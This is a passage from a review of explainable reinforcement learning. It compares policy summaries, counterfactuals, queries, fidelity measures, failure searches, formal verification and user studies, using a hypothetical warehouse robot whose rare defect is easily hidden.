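|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
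| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Half of the agents score below 0.8 on at least one of the two measures, so the paper's description of both as consistently above 0.8 is true only of the means. A precision of 0.839 means that roughly one claim in six lacked support.

All the experts rejected one invented claim, that the agent in Crossing "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent has no action for checking. Its captions describe its surroundings at every step, and the model probably rewrote such a description as an action.

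Another claim is that the Lava Gap agent consistently jumps the gap. The paper lists the agent's 100% success rate as support, but agents in this game can't jump. They walk through an opening in the lava, and the success rate only measures how often they get across.

Precision was highest for a Crafter agent that chose every action at random. The model's summary describes this agent as predictable and faults it for not learning from past failures. The six points printed in the paper do not mention that its actions are random. The experts had to judge from a short video, in which a random agent may well look incompetent, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with the policy would be. This evidence is weakest for rare behaviour, because a fault missing from both the video and the summary does not lower either score.

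### Preferred, but no better for identifying agents

In one study, 192 participants watched a video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent from the Unlock game, then rated the SySLLM text and a HIGHLIGHTS video of 20 clips. The text scored higher on all eight scales, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. Some liked that it gave reasons. One wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and that the text explained why.

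The reasons a summary gives for the agent's actions are the hardest part to verify. The captions record only what the agent saw and did, so any explanation of why it turned is the language model's interpretation.

In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos, each showing a different agent. They did this for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

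## How much of the policy each technique covers, and how summaries oversimplify it

Some explanations have shown the warehouse robot's defect and others have missed it, sometimes because of a single setting. Coverage and fidelity make the explanations easier to compare, but neither has a standard formula. Qing and colleagues found no agreed criteria for evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI in general, calls earlier definitions of coverage vague.

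### Defining coverage and fidelity

An explanation E can be treated as a partial copy of the policy π. It gives an action for the states in some set D and nothing for the others. If d(s) is the share of time steps that the agent spends in state s, then

coverage = Σ d(s)

fidelity = Σ d(s) × 1[E(s) = π(s)] / coverage

where both sums are over the states in D, and 1[…] is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. Multiplying coverage by fidelity gives the share of steps that the explanation describes correctly.

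Multiplying coverage by fidelity can hide whether rules misdescribe a state or leave it out. Suppose a recording of the robot lacks state 111, and a program uses it to answer the manager's "when" questions. If the program treats 111 as a "don't care", its rules cover every state, with a fidelity of 99.5%. If it treats 111 as a non-match, the rules cover 99.5% of steps, with a fidelity of 100%. Both sets of rules describe 99.5% of steps correctly, but the first makes a false claim about 111 and the second makes no claim about it. *Unifying VXAI* lists coverage as a separate requirement but combines correctness and completeness under fidelity, on the grounds that they are too entangled to separate. Under that definition, misdescribing 111 and leaving it out could both lower the same score.

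*ReShap* (2026) uses a formula that weights every state equally, rather than by how often the agent visits it. The manager's rule (charge if the battery is low, otherwise wait if a person is present, otherwise go) matches the robot in seven states out of eight, so it would score 87.5% with equal weights instead of 99.5% with weights based on visits. Equal weights make rare states count for more, but thirty predicates allow a billion states, which is too many to average over. In practice, the average has to come from recorded states, and a state missing from the recording gets no weight.

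"Fidelity" also has a different meaning. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers disturb the states or features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall means higher fidelity. An explanation that marked state 111 would score badly on this test. If the tester replaced the robot's action there with a random one, the robot would drive at people a third of the time instead of every time, so its performance would improve.

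### How a high average hides a rare error

The manager's rule gets very different scores depending on which steps are included.

| Steps included | Share of all steps | Steps on which the rule matches the robot |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100% | 99.5% |
| Person in the aisle | 14% | 96.4% |
| Person in the aisle, low battery | 2% | 75% |
| Person in the aisle, low battery, parcel | 0.5% | 0% |

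The figure of 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, since the uninformative rule "always go" would score 75.5%. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses a related measure, the activation rate, which is how often the rule for an action applies when the agent takes that action. The rule "go if the battery is fine and the aisle is clear" applies to 99.3% of the steps in which the robot goes, and in the other 0.7% the robot is driving at a person.

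The explanation with the highest fidelity can be one that hides the defect. If the manager wants a rule that mentions only the battery and the person, the rule has to give the same action for 110 and 111, because only the parcel distinguishes them. A rule that gives "charge" for both is wrong in 111 and scores 99.5%, while one that gives "go" for both is wrong in 110 and scores 98.5%. A program that maximises fidelity would choose the first rule, although the second would rightly alarm the manager.

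Published scores can be high for similar reasons. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents that switch between a task policy and a safety policy. One of its several fidelity measures is how often the explanation correctly identifies which policy the agent used. The highest score was 94.7%, for an agent that estimated risks as low and so left most actions to its task policy. An explanation that always named the task policy would also have scored well for this agent.

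Terra and colleagues report both accuracy and recall for the rules they extract from textual explanations. When they described each feature in Mountain Car as either "low" or "high", accuracy was 87.9% but recall was only 62.7%. Recall here appears to weight the game's three actions equally. The figures would fit rules that were right about 94% of the time for two common actions and never predicted a rarer third. With five levels per feature, recall rose by 29 points to 91.6%, while accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

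They also run the extracted rules in place of the agent and measure the reward. This shows whether the rules work as a policy, which is useful for someone who wants to replace the agent with them, but it is a poor test of whether they describe the agent. The manager's rule would probably earn more reward than the warehouse robot because it is wrong about what the robot does in state 111, where the rule charges and the robot drives at someone.

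### What limits each technique

A counterfactual covers one decision and the states around it. A query covers anything that its predicates can express and the recording contains, if the user thinks to ask about it. A summary covers what its selection rule or state grouping keeps. The table applies the definition of coverage to examples from earlier sections.

| Explanation | States covered | Coverage | What happens to state 111 |
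|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest counterfactual for 110, with a tie broken in favour of 010 | 110, 010 | 7.5% | Left out |
| All nearest counterfactuals for 110 | 110, 010, 111 | 8% | Shown |
| Answers to "when" questions, full recording | All eight | 100% | Described correctly |
| The same answers, 111 missing and treated as "don't care" | All eight | 100% | Described wrongly |
| Two-clip HIGHLIGHTS summary | 010, 011 | 12% | Left out |
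| Graph with one node per action | All eight | 100% | Hidden in the "go" node |

An explanation with low coverage can still reveal the defect. Suppose the manager picks a random step from normal operation and asks for every state, one change away, in which the robot would act differently. The list includes 111 if the robot was in 011, 101 or 110, which together account for 12.5% of steps. The robot spends another 0.5% of steps in 111 itself, so each request has a 13% chance of revealing the defect, compared with 0.5% for watching a step. After 22 requests, the manager has a more than 95% chance of having seen it at least once. Extra predicates would make the lists longer but wouldn't change these odds, as long as the defect depended only on the original three. The advantage disappears if the program gives only one counterfactual or selects for familiar states.

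Queries can fail even when the recording is complete, because the predicates may be too coarse. Terra and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method to CartPole, a pole-balancing game, and to Mountain Car, with two levels per feature. The method gave no explanation for either game because every combination of feature values appeared in the recorded data for the agent's actions, which left no condition to report.

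Every clip in a HIGHLIGHTS video summary shows something the agent really did, so the summary has perfect fidelity, but it covers little of the policy and the viewer has to guess the rest. A written description, such as a graph or a set of rules, includes those generalisations, so it can cover the whole policy but get parts of it wrong.

### How much recording it takes

Any method that works from recordings needs at least one example of the defect. If the robot spends a share p of its time in a state and the recorded steps are independent, the probability that n steps all miss the state is

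(1 − p)ⁿ

For state 111, p is 0.005, so a 200-step recording misses it with probability 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37. Getting that below 5% takes 598 steps. For rare states in general, it takes about 3/p steps, so a defect that occurred once in 10,000 steps would need a recording of about 30,000. The 500 steps that Liu and colleagues allow for their graphs would miss such a defect 95% of the time.

In practice, steps aren't independent, because each state leads to the next. If the robot stayed in state 111 for five steps on each visit, it would enter that state only once every 1,000 steps on average. A continuous recording of 600 steps would miss it about 55% of the time, compared with 5% if steps were independent. Many short recordings from different days would be less likely to miss the state than one long recording of the same total length.

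Even when the defect is recorded, a summary of 598 steps may contain only one example of it, and the program can still discard that example.

### What a summary leaves out or merges

The simplest way for a summary to miss the defect is through its choice of what to show. HIGHLIGHTS would leave out state 111 even after recording it many times, because the robot's Q-values make it look unimportant. Chance can also skew the selection. For example, every clip of one of Amitai and Amir's driving agents happened to show it in the bottom lane.

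The clearest evidence that people overlook omissions is the Pong study by Huang and colleagues, in which a missing critical state did not lower participants' trust. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people assumed the policy could handle similar cases. The study had only about 12 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall in trust. In their driving study, seeing critical states made people trust even the worse policy more, so a summary can increase trust in a flawed agent.

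Merging loses information in a different way: the summary still covers every state but no longer distinguishes between some of them. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied policies with memory that an earlier method had converted into finite-state machines, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Each state in a machine has one action, and the agent's next observation determines which state follows. A standard algorithm then merges states to make the machine as small as possible without changing what it does. For the game Pong, it reduced 383 states to 3 with no loss of score.

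Danesh and colleagues found even a machine this small very hard to interpret. Frames that looked quite different to a person ended up in the same state, because the algorithm preserves the machine's logic without taking account of what the states mean. So an explanation can reproduce an agent's behaviour very closely and still explain little. Merging states can also change the behaviour. For one agent in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, going from 1,389 states to 19 lowered the average score from 205 to 147.

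Danesh and colleagues instead start with the full machine and make only simple reductions, such as drawing a long chain of steps without choices as a single arrow. The diagram is larger, but it still shows every point where the agent's next move depends on what it sees.

### Reporting only what usually happens

A summary that separates unlike cases may still report only the most common one. When one condition leads to several actions, Terra and colleagues' rules give only the action the agent takes most often. Their program also drops rare conditions before writing the explanation. The table shows the effect on three measures, averaged over the four test environments. F1 combines precision and recall.

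| Share of each group kept | Recorded states with no matching rule | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1% | 64.6% | 53.0% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 67.4% | 54.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

Terra and colleagues conclude that the rare conditions are most likely outliers and settle on 70%. This is a reasonable way to improve the average, but it can also leave out a rare defect. When no rule matches a state, the program uses the rule with the closest condition. For the warehouse robot, the three states closest to 111 are 011, where it waits, and 101 and 110, where it charges. Using the rule for any of these states, the program would fill the gap at 111 with a sensible action that the robot doesn't take.

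Boggess and colleagues' idea of representing a team by its most frequent diagram has the same problem. In one test, that diagram would have described only one episode in 100.

### Claims that the recording doesn't support

Selection, merging and averaging all remove information. A language model can also add false information, as when SySLLM's summary described an agent as checking for walls, an action it didn't have. Readers may trust such claims more than their own impressions. One participant in Admoni and colleagues' study called the information in the text "objective" and their own interpretation of the video subjective. This is only one comment, but it was mistaken, because the text was already an interpretation and the video showed real behaviour.

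Viewers add unsupported claims of their own. In Frost and colleagues' experiment, for example, people expected an agent to keep succeeding in an unfamiliar room. Researchers do this too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how reinforcement learning papers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation rather than only saying where the agent's attention lay, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

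*How do I fool you?* (2019), a paper on classifiers, defines a misleading explanation as one that leads users to trust an untrustworthy model. The paper defines fidelity separately and tests for misleading explanations with a user study. The manager's rule would be misleading in this sense if its 99.5% fidelity persuaded the manager to let the robot work near people.

### Reporting fidelity for subgroups

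The easiest remedy is to calculate fidelity for many subgroups of the recorded steps and report those with the lowest scores. For the warehouse robot, the program could try every combination of two predicates and their values. Steps with a person and a low battery would score lowest, at 75%, and the manager could then examine them. Adding the predicate for the parcel would isolate the defect.

Thirty predicates give 1,740 subgroups defined by two features and 32,480 defined by three. A computer can check them all quickly, but a person can't read them all, and many of the mismatches will be harmless. Someone still has to decide that errors near people matter more than errors in an empty aisle. The report also needs to list the number of steps in each subgroup, because subgroup scores can't be used to find problems in states the robot never recorded, and a fidelity of 100% based on two steps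 is weak evidence.

Comparing two versions of an agent can also reveal differences that an average hides. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then compared its policies from before and after the update. Demonstrations chosen to contrast the two policies clearly made participants significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when the policy had become worse. As with DISAGREEMENTS, this comparison would not reveal a defect that both versions share.

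### Searching for failure states

A program can search for an agent's failures instead of relying on them to appear in a recording. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) trains a neural network to generate images of an agent's environment, then searches for images that have a chosen effect on the agent.

The generator compresses each recorded frame into 100 numbers and learns to redraw the frame from them. Small details such as the ball in Pong can matter a great deal, so training penalizes errors more heavily in the parts of the image that influence the agent most. It also penalizes differences between the agent's outputs for the redrawn frame and for the original. After training, the program adjusts the 100 numbers to find an image that meets the user's target. The target might be a high Q-value for one action, a large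 gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, or a low Q-value for even the best action, meaning the agent predicts a poor outcome whatever it does.

In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, the researchers asked for images in which the agent gave a high value to each action. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, and these appeared for every action, even though the only sensible one at that point is to go up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. When the researchers ran the agent, it mostly died by suffocation.

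They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then generated images in which the agent expected a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned that hitting people was bad. When they tested it with pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, the agent ran them over.

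For the warehouse robot, searching for a large gap between the best and worst actions is the same as using the HIGHLIGHTS score, so it would rank state 111 last. Searching for states where even the best action has a low value would rank it first. The method uses a smoothed maximum, which gives 4.85 for 111 and 5.00 for 110, the next lowest (with the smoothing parameter set to 1). State 111 comes first partly by luck, since it would have come sixth if the robot's mistaken estimates there had been 2 points higher. The driving agent's flaw didn't stand out in such a search, and the researchers found it only by noticing what was missing from the images. The Pong study suggests that ordinary users may not notice such omissions.

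Rupprecht and colleagues needed only 10,000 frames and about four hours on one graphics card to train each generator. The search can also produce images unlike the recorded frames. In 73% of the generated images, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from those in the most similar training frame. However, nothing guarantees that the agent could ever reach the generated state, or that the image is accurate enough for the agent to act as it would on a real frame. When the researchers made agents play from redrawn frames, the Pong agent scored as well as before, but the score of the agent for Q*bert, another Atari game, fell from 64 to 31. A suspicious image is therefore a reason to test the agent in the real environment, as they did in both cases.

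### Testing an inference by changing the situation

Atrey and colleagues recommend turning an impression of an agent into a claim that an experiment could refute. The claim should specify which features matter, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour results. The researcher then uses the claim to predict whether and how a change to the situation will affect the agent's behaviour, makes the change and checks the prediction.

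One of Atrey and colleagues' examples is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Good players make a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent were responding to tunnels, the highlight should have moved too, but it became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. The highlight therefore depended heavily on location.

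In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score, suggesting that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the screen in four ways, for example by resetting it at intervals or counting down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died sooner, so the displayed score did affect it. But the saliency maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.

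Danesh and colleagues changed the policy instead of the game, removing all but one option at each point where the agent's next move depended on the screen. The agent's score didn't fall in any of the seven Atari games they tested. One Space Invaders agent had 102 such points and needed none of them. These agents could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so any account of how they used the screen to plan their moves would have been wrong. A fixed sequence kept working because the games were deterministic. In Lunar Lander, the same procedure removed only 11 of one agent's 195 decision points.

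A similar experiment would work well for the warehouse robot. Someone who has watched a HIGHLIGHTS summary will probably conclude that the robot waits for people. To test this, the manager can take random moments when the aisle is clear, add a person in the simulator and see what the robot does. The robot is in state 101 for 5 of every 86 steps when the aisle is clear, and adding a person to that state produces 111. About 50 tests would give a 95% chance of finding the defect, while watching the robot would take 598 steps to give the same chance.

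The main drawback is the need for a simulator that lets the user set the state directly. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of Atari games rewritten for this purpose. They warn that repeated changes wouldn't work well on agents with memory, which may respond to earlier changes as well as the current one. Each experiment also tests only one claim, so someone must first think of the right claim to test.

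### Proving that the policy never does something

Formal verification looks for a proof that covers every state in a given range, including those the agent has never visited. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the process: the user supplies a trained policy and a safety property, and a solver returns a counterexample, a guarantee, or a list of unsafe regions. For the warehouse robot, the property could be

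for every state s, if P is true in s, then π(s) ≠ go

Checking this for eight states takes a moment. Thirty predicates give about 537 million states with a person in the aisle, and checking them at 1,000 per second would take six days. With continuous measurements, checking every state is impossible.

One family of solvers, which uses bound propagation, avoids this by working out the lowest and highest value that each output of the network could have across a whole region of states. Suppose a solver could find the exact range for each of the robot's Q-values:

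1. For all states with a person, Q(go) lies between −10 and 5.0 and Q(wait) between −5 and 7. Q(charge) lies between 4.7 and 5. The ranges overlap, so the solver can't rule out "go" and splits the region by battery level.
2. With a good battery, Q(go) is at most −8 and Q(wait) is at least 6. The robot never goes here, and the solver has proved it without checking the two states separately.
3. With a low battery, Q(go) could be as high as 5.0 and Q(charge) as low as 4.7. The solver splits this region by parcel.
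4. Without a parcel, Q(go) is −9 and Q(charge) is 5, so the robot doesn't go. With a parcel, Q(go) is 5.0 and the other two values are lower. The solver returns 111 as a counterexample.

This search does not depend on how often the robot visits 111. The robot's Q-values there are wrong, but that doesn't affect the search either, because the property concerns only the action they lead to.

Real solvers usually find wider ranges than the exact ones, so they may need many more splits before they can decide. According to the survey, some methods are complete, meaning they always reach an answer, only when combined with exhaustive splitting or linear programming. The survey also describes a trade-off between how strong a guarantee is and which kinds of policy and property a method can handle. Methods that check one step at a time can prove that the robot never chooses "go" near a person, but not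 that it never runs out of battery, because that depends on a sequence of steps and on how the warehouse responds. Probabilistic methods can be more flexible but leave some chance of error. In the simplest version, 598 independent steps without a failure would give 95% confidence that failures make up less than 0.5% of steps.

Verification can check a claim from an explanation. If a summary suggests that the robot never drives at people, the solver can confirm this or find an exception. *COOL-MC* (2026) combines verification and explanation for policies that manage stocks of blood platelets. The hard part is writing the property to check. "A person is in the aisle" is easy to express if it is one of the robot's predicates, but if the robot sees only camera images, someone would have to define which of all possible images contain a person. The user also has to think of the property. A manager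 who proved that a repaired robot never drives at people would still not know whether it might wait for them until its battery ran out.

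## User studies that compare or combine explanations

An explanation can match a policy closely and still mislead people about it, so researchers also have to test explanations on people. Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each has its own agents, questions and baseline. A few studies avoid this problem by using several kinds of explanation for the same task.

### Working out what an agent wants

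In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell from an explanation what an agent is trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned a point for every dot it ate, and another for every energy pill or ghost. The third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each time step, so its best strategy was to get caught quickly.

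The 100 participants saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and picked that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions with each type of explanation. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each type helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | What it shows | Correct goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of what the agent did at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
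| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best participant got 9 of the 16 questions right. Only the video led to scores clearly above guessing for every goal, ranging from 40.5% to 69.3%. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so participants only had to notice the minus sign.

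With the next-action sentence, people recognised the agent trying to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers with this explanation, so part of that score probably reflects a general tendency to choose it. The saliency maps misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong, and people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people think matter for a given goal differ from those the network relies on.

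People were also overconfident. With saliency maps, they felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. With the next-action sentence, 21% of the "very confident" answers were right. Ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the goal, although it led to far fewer correct answers. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last in the ratings. For each type of explanation, people's ratings of their understanding did not correlate with their accuracy.

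Some participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Both problems would push scores towards 25%, but they can't explain why the video did so much better than the rest.

The study can't be used to rank counterfactuals, query systems and standard policy summaries, because none of the four explanations it tested belongs to those types. The video comes closest, since it resembles a clip from a summary or a search result, but the program picks it for its similarity to the current moment. The video's success is encouraging for techniques that show several steps of behaviour, because an agent's goal becomes clearer over time.

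When Huber and colleagues tested GANterfactual-RL, counterfactual images roughly doubled people's scores for identifying what mattered most to Pacman agents, even though a counterfactual state concerns a single decision, as the two least successful explanations do. This suggests that explaining a single decision can reveal an agent's priorities if the contrast is informative.

In SySLLM's user study, three-quarters of participants preferred its text summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video, but the text did not make them significantly better at identifying agents.

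### Splitting a Q-value into its rewards

A Q-value is a single number, so it can't show whether an agent avoids an action because it expects a collision or a delay. Reward decomposition separates these reasons. The designer sorts the rewards into types, and the agent learns a Q-value for each type c. It then chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, update each component using only the reward of its own type:

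Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α(R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the agent's next action. Because that choice depends on the total, all the components describe the same policy. A chart with one bar for each component shows what the agent expects from each action.

Suppose the warehouse robot had learned this way, and its Q-values broke down as follows.

| State (LPC) | Action | Deliveries | Collisions | Battery | Total |
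|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | go | 12 | −20 | 0 | −8 |
| 011 | wait | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 111 | go | 9 | −1 | −3 | 5.0 |
| 111 | wait | 6.8 | 0 | −2 | 4.8 |

In 011, the large collision penalty explains why the robot waits. In 111, the penalty has almost vanished, although a person is still in the aisle. The manager could see from this that the robot has made an error and hasn't learned to put deliveries ahead of safety. But the manager would have to look at 111 first, and the designer would have to set up the components before training.

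### Adding reward bars to a summary

Reward bars can explain the states that a policy summary selects. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this combination with 127 people for driving agents and 159 for Pacman agents. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Some watched short videos of these moments, while others saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, all participants said which one mattered more to the agent or whether the agent was indifferent.

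The bars provided most of the benefit. People who saw them did significantly better in both games, and even those who saw bars with randomly chosen moments did better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars. The choice of moments made no significant difference overall when bars were shown. Without them, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random moments in Pacman but not in the motorway game. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured reward decomposition, since it asked people to rank rewards and the bars show how much each reward contributes.

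The combination appears to have helped even when an agent's priorities were close. The table shows how often people identified the correct priority in two such cases.

| What participants saw | Driving agent: speed over changing lanes | Pacman agent: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

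This is weak evidence. In the Pacman case, no group reached the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers, and HIGHLIGHTS did just as well without reward bars. In the driving case, the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably. Amitai and colleagues found a clearer gain from combining reward bars with COViz's videos of alternative outcomes.

The designer's choice of components also limits what the bars can show. The driving agents lost 3 points for crashing, but their bars covered only the three positive rewards. If the warehouse robot's bars had no separate component for collisions, the manager couldn't see that the expected penalty was missing in 111.

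### Adding saliency maps to a summary

When the local explanation was a saliency map, the summary provided most of the benefit instead. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people five clips from each of three Pacman agents. One agent had trained on the normal game score, one only on power pills, and one with an extra penalty for getting caught by ghosts. They chose the clips either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps as green highlights on the video.

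Participants chose which agent in each pair should play for them, picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and described each agent's strategy. The object score in the table is the total for all three agents, with points deducted for wrong choices.

| What participants saw | Chose the better agent | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
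| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than random clips on both tasks without saliency maps, but only on the object score with them. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either score. People who saw them alongside HIGHLIGHTS-DIV wrote somewhat more accurate descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because they noticed that the agents focused on the area around Pacman, but this improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088).

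Most participants didn't mention the highlights when they explained their answers. Some comments suggest that the highlights were hard to follow in a moving video, which is why Septon and colleagues later used still images. Some people in pilot studies also misread the highlights, thinking an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at.

### Describing an agent and predicting its actions

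Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars, without a policy summary. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent's tank had to attack one of several objects. They showed the same 14 decisions to 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw only the game. At each decision, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

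The researchers scored these descriptions for four main ideas, such as whether the agent tried to maximise its score and whether it preferred large, healthy targets. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. Reward bars and saliency maps also seemed to teach people different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps.

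Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the group with none made the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while those with none could rely on a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy. At two decisions involving enemy tanks, however, the groups with reward bars did better, because the bars showed that the agent gave little weight to tanks. Averaging over all the decisions would have hidden these opposite effects.

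The extra information also took effort to process. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

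The agent also had a flaw. Its reward bars often showed large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. It had learned to expect these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and the estimates remained after the random attacks stopped. Only eight people described the flaw, about one in eight of those who had seen reward bars, and nobody who hadn't seen the bars described it. The warehouse robot has the opposite flaw, expecting too small a penalty, and a manager could easily overlook that too.

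### What the usual measures test

These studies measure different kinds of understanding, so a technique can do well in one and badly in another.

| Measure | What participants do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do in a given state | The agent's reasons, and its behaviour in states outside the test |
| Choice between agents | Pick the agent that will perform better | Why it performs better, and rare faults that barely affect its score |
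| Goal | Say what the agent is trying to achieve, or rank its priorities | Situations in which it acts against its own goal |
| Finding a fault | Identify what is wrong with an agent or what triggers the problem | Whether they would have looked for a fault without a prompt |
| Self-report | Rate their understanding, confidence or satisfaction | Whether their understanding is correct |

Whether saliency maps help people depends on what a study measures. They didn't help people identify goals in the study by Towers and colleagues. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people predicted a Pacman agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps and plain screenshots. But in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), saliency maps helped people find a fault that most missed in ordinary videos. An agent playing Breakout had learned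 to rely on "hint" pixels that the researchers had added to the screen. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of people thought it relied mainly on the ball. With saliency maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels. The fault was in what the agent looked at, which is the only thing a saliency map shows directly.

Results for counterfactuals vary even between studies that use the same measure. Olson and colleagues' counterfactual images helped people find an agent's blind spot, but *ACTER* reports that counterfactual sequences of actions did not help non-experts diagnose or correct crashes in a driving task. This may be because people had to connect a chain of actions to an outcome. Huber and colleagues' counterfactual images helped people work out the priorities of Pacman agents but did not help them choose which agent should play.

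Different measures would favour different explanations of the warehouse robot's policy. Suppose one manager watches a two-clip HIGHLIGHTS summary in which the robot waits for people, and another sees the nearest counterfactuals for state 110, including state 111, in which the robot drives at someone. If they are asked what the robot's reward function favours, the first manager will probably say, correctly, that safety comes before deliveries, while the second may say the opposite. If they have to predict the robot's action at ten random moments, state 111 probably won't come up, so the second manager's extra knowledge wouldn't improve their predictions. If the managers have to choose between this robot and a much clumsier one, the first would choose correctly, while the second might reject the better robot.

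Only the fault-finding test would clearly favour the second manager. That test also matters most for deciding whether to let the robot work near people. Someone choosing which of two robots will deliver more parcels would learn more from the agent-comparison test.

### Counterfactuals, queries and summaries on one task

A literature search found no user study that tested counterfactuals, queries and summaries on the same task. The closest studies compared two of the three. Frost and colleagues compared counterfactual runs with clips of critical moments, and the small ASQ-IT study compared searching for clips with watching a HIGHLIGHTS summary.

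A fair comparison of counterfactuals, queries and summaries would be hard to design, because a counterfactual needs a starting state and a query needs a question, while a summary needs neither. If the researchers chose the starting state, their choice could determine the result. For example, the nearest counterfactuals for state 110 include the warehouse robot's defect, but those for 000 don't. Telling participants that the robot sometimes drives at people would give query users an equally large advantage, since they could search for that behavior.

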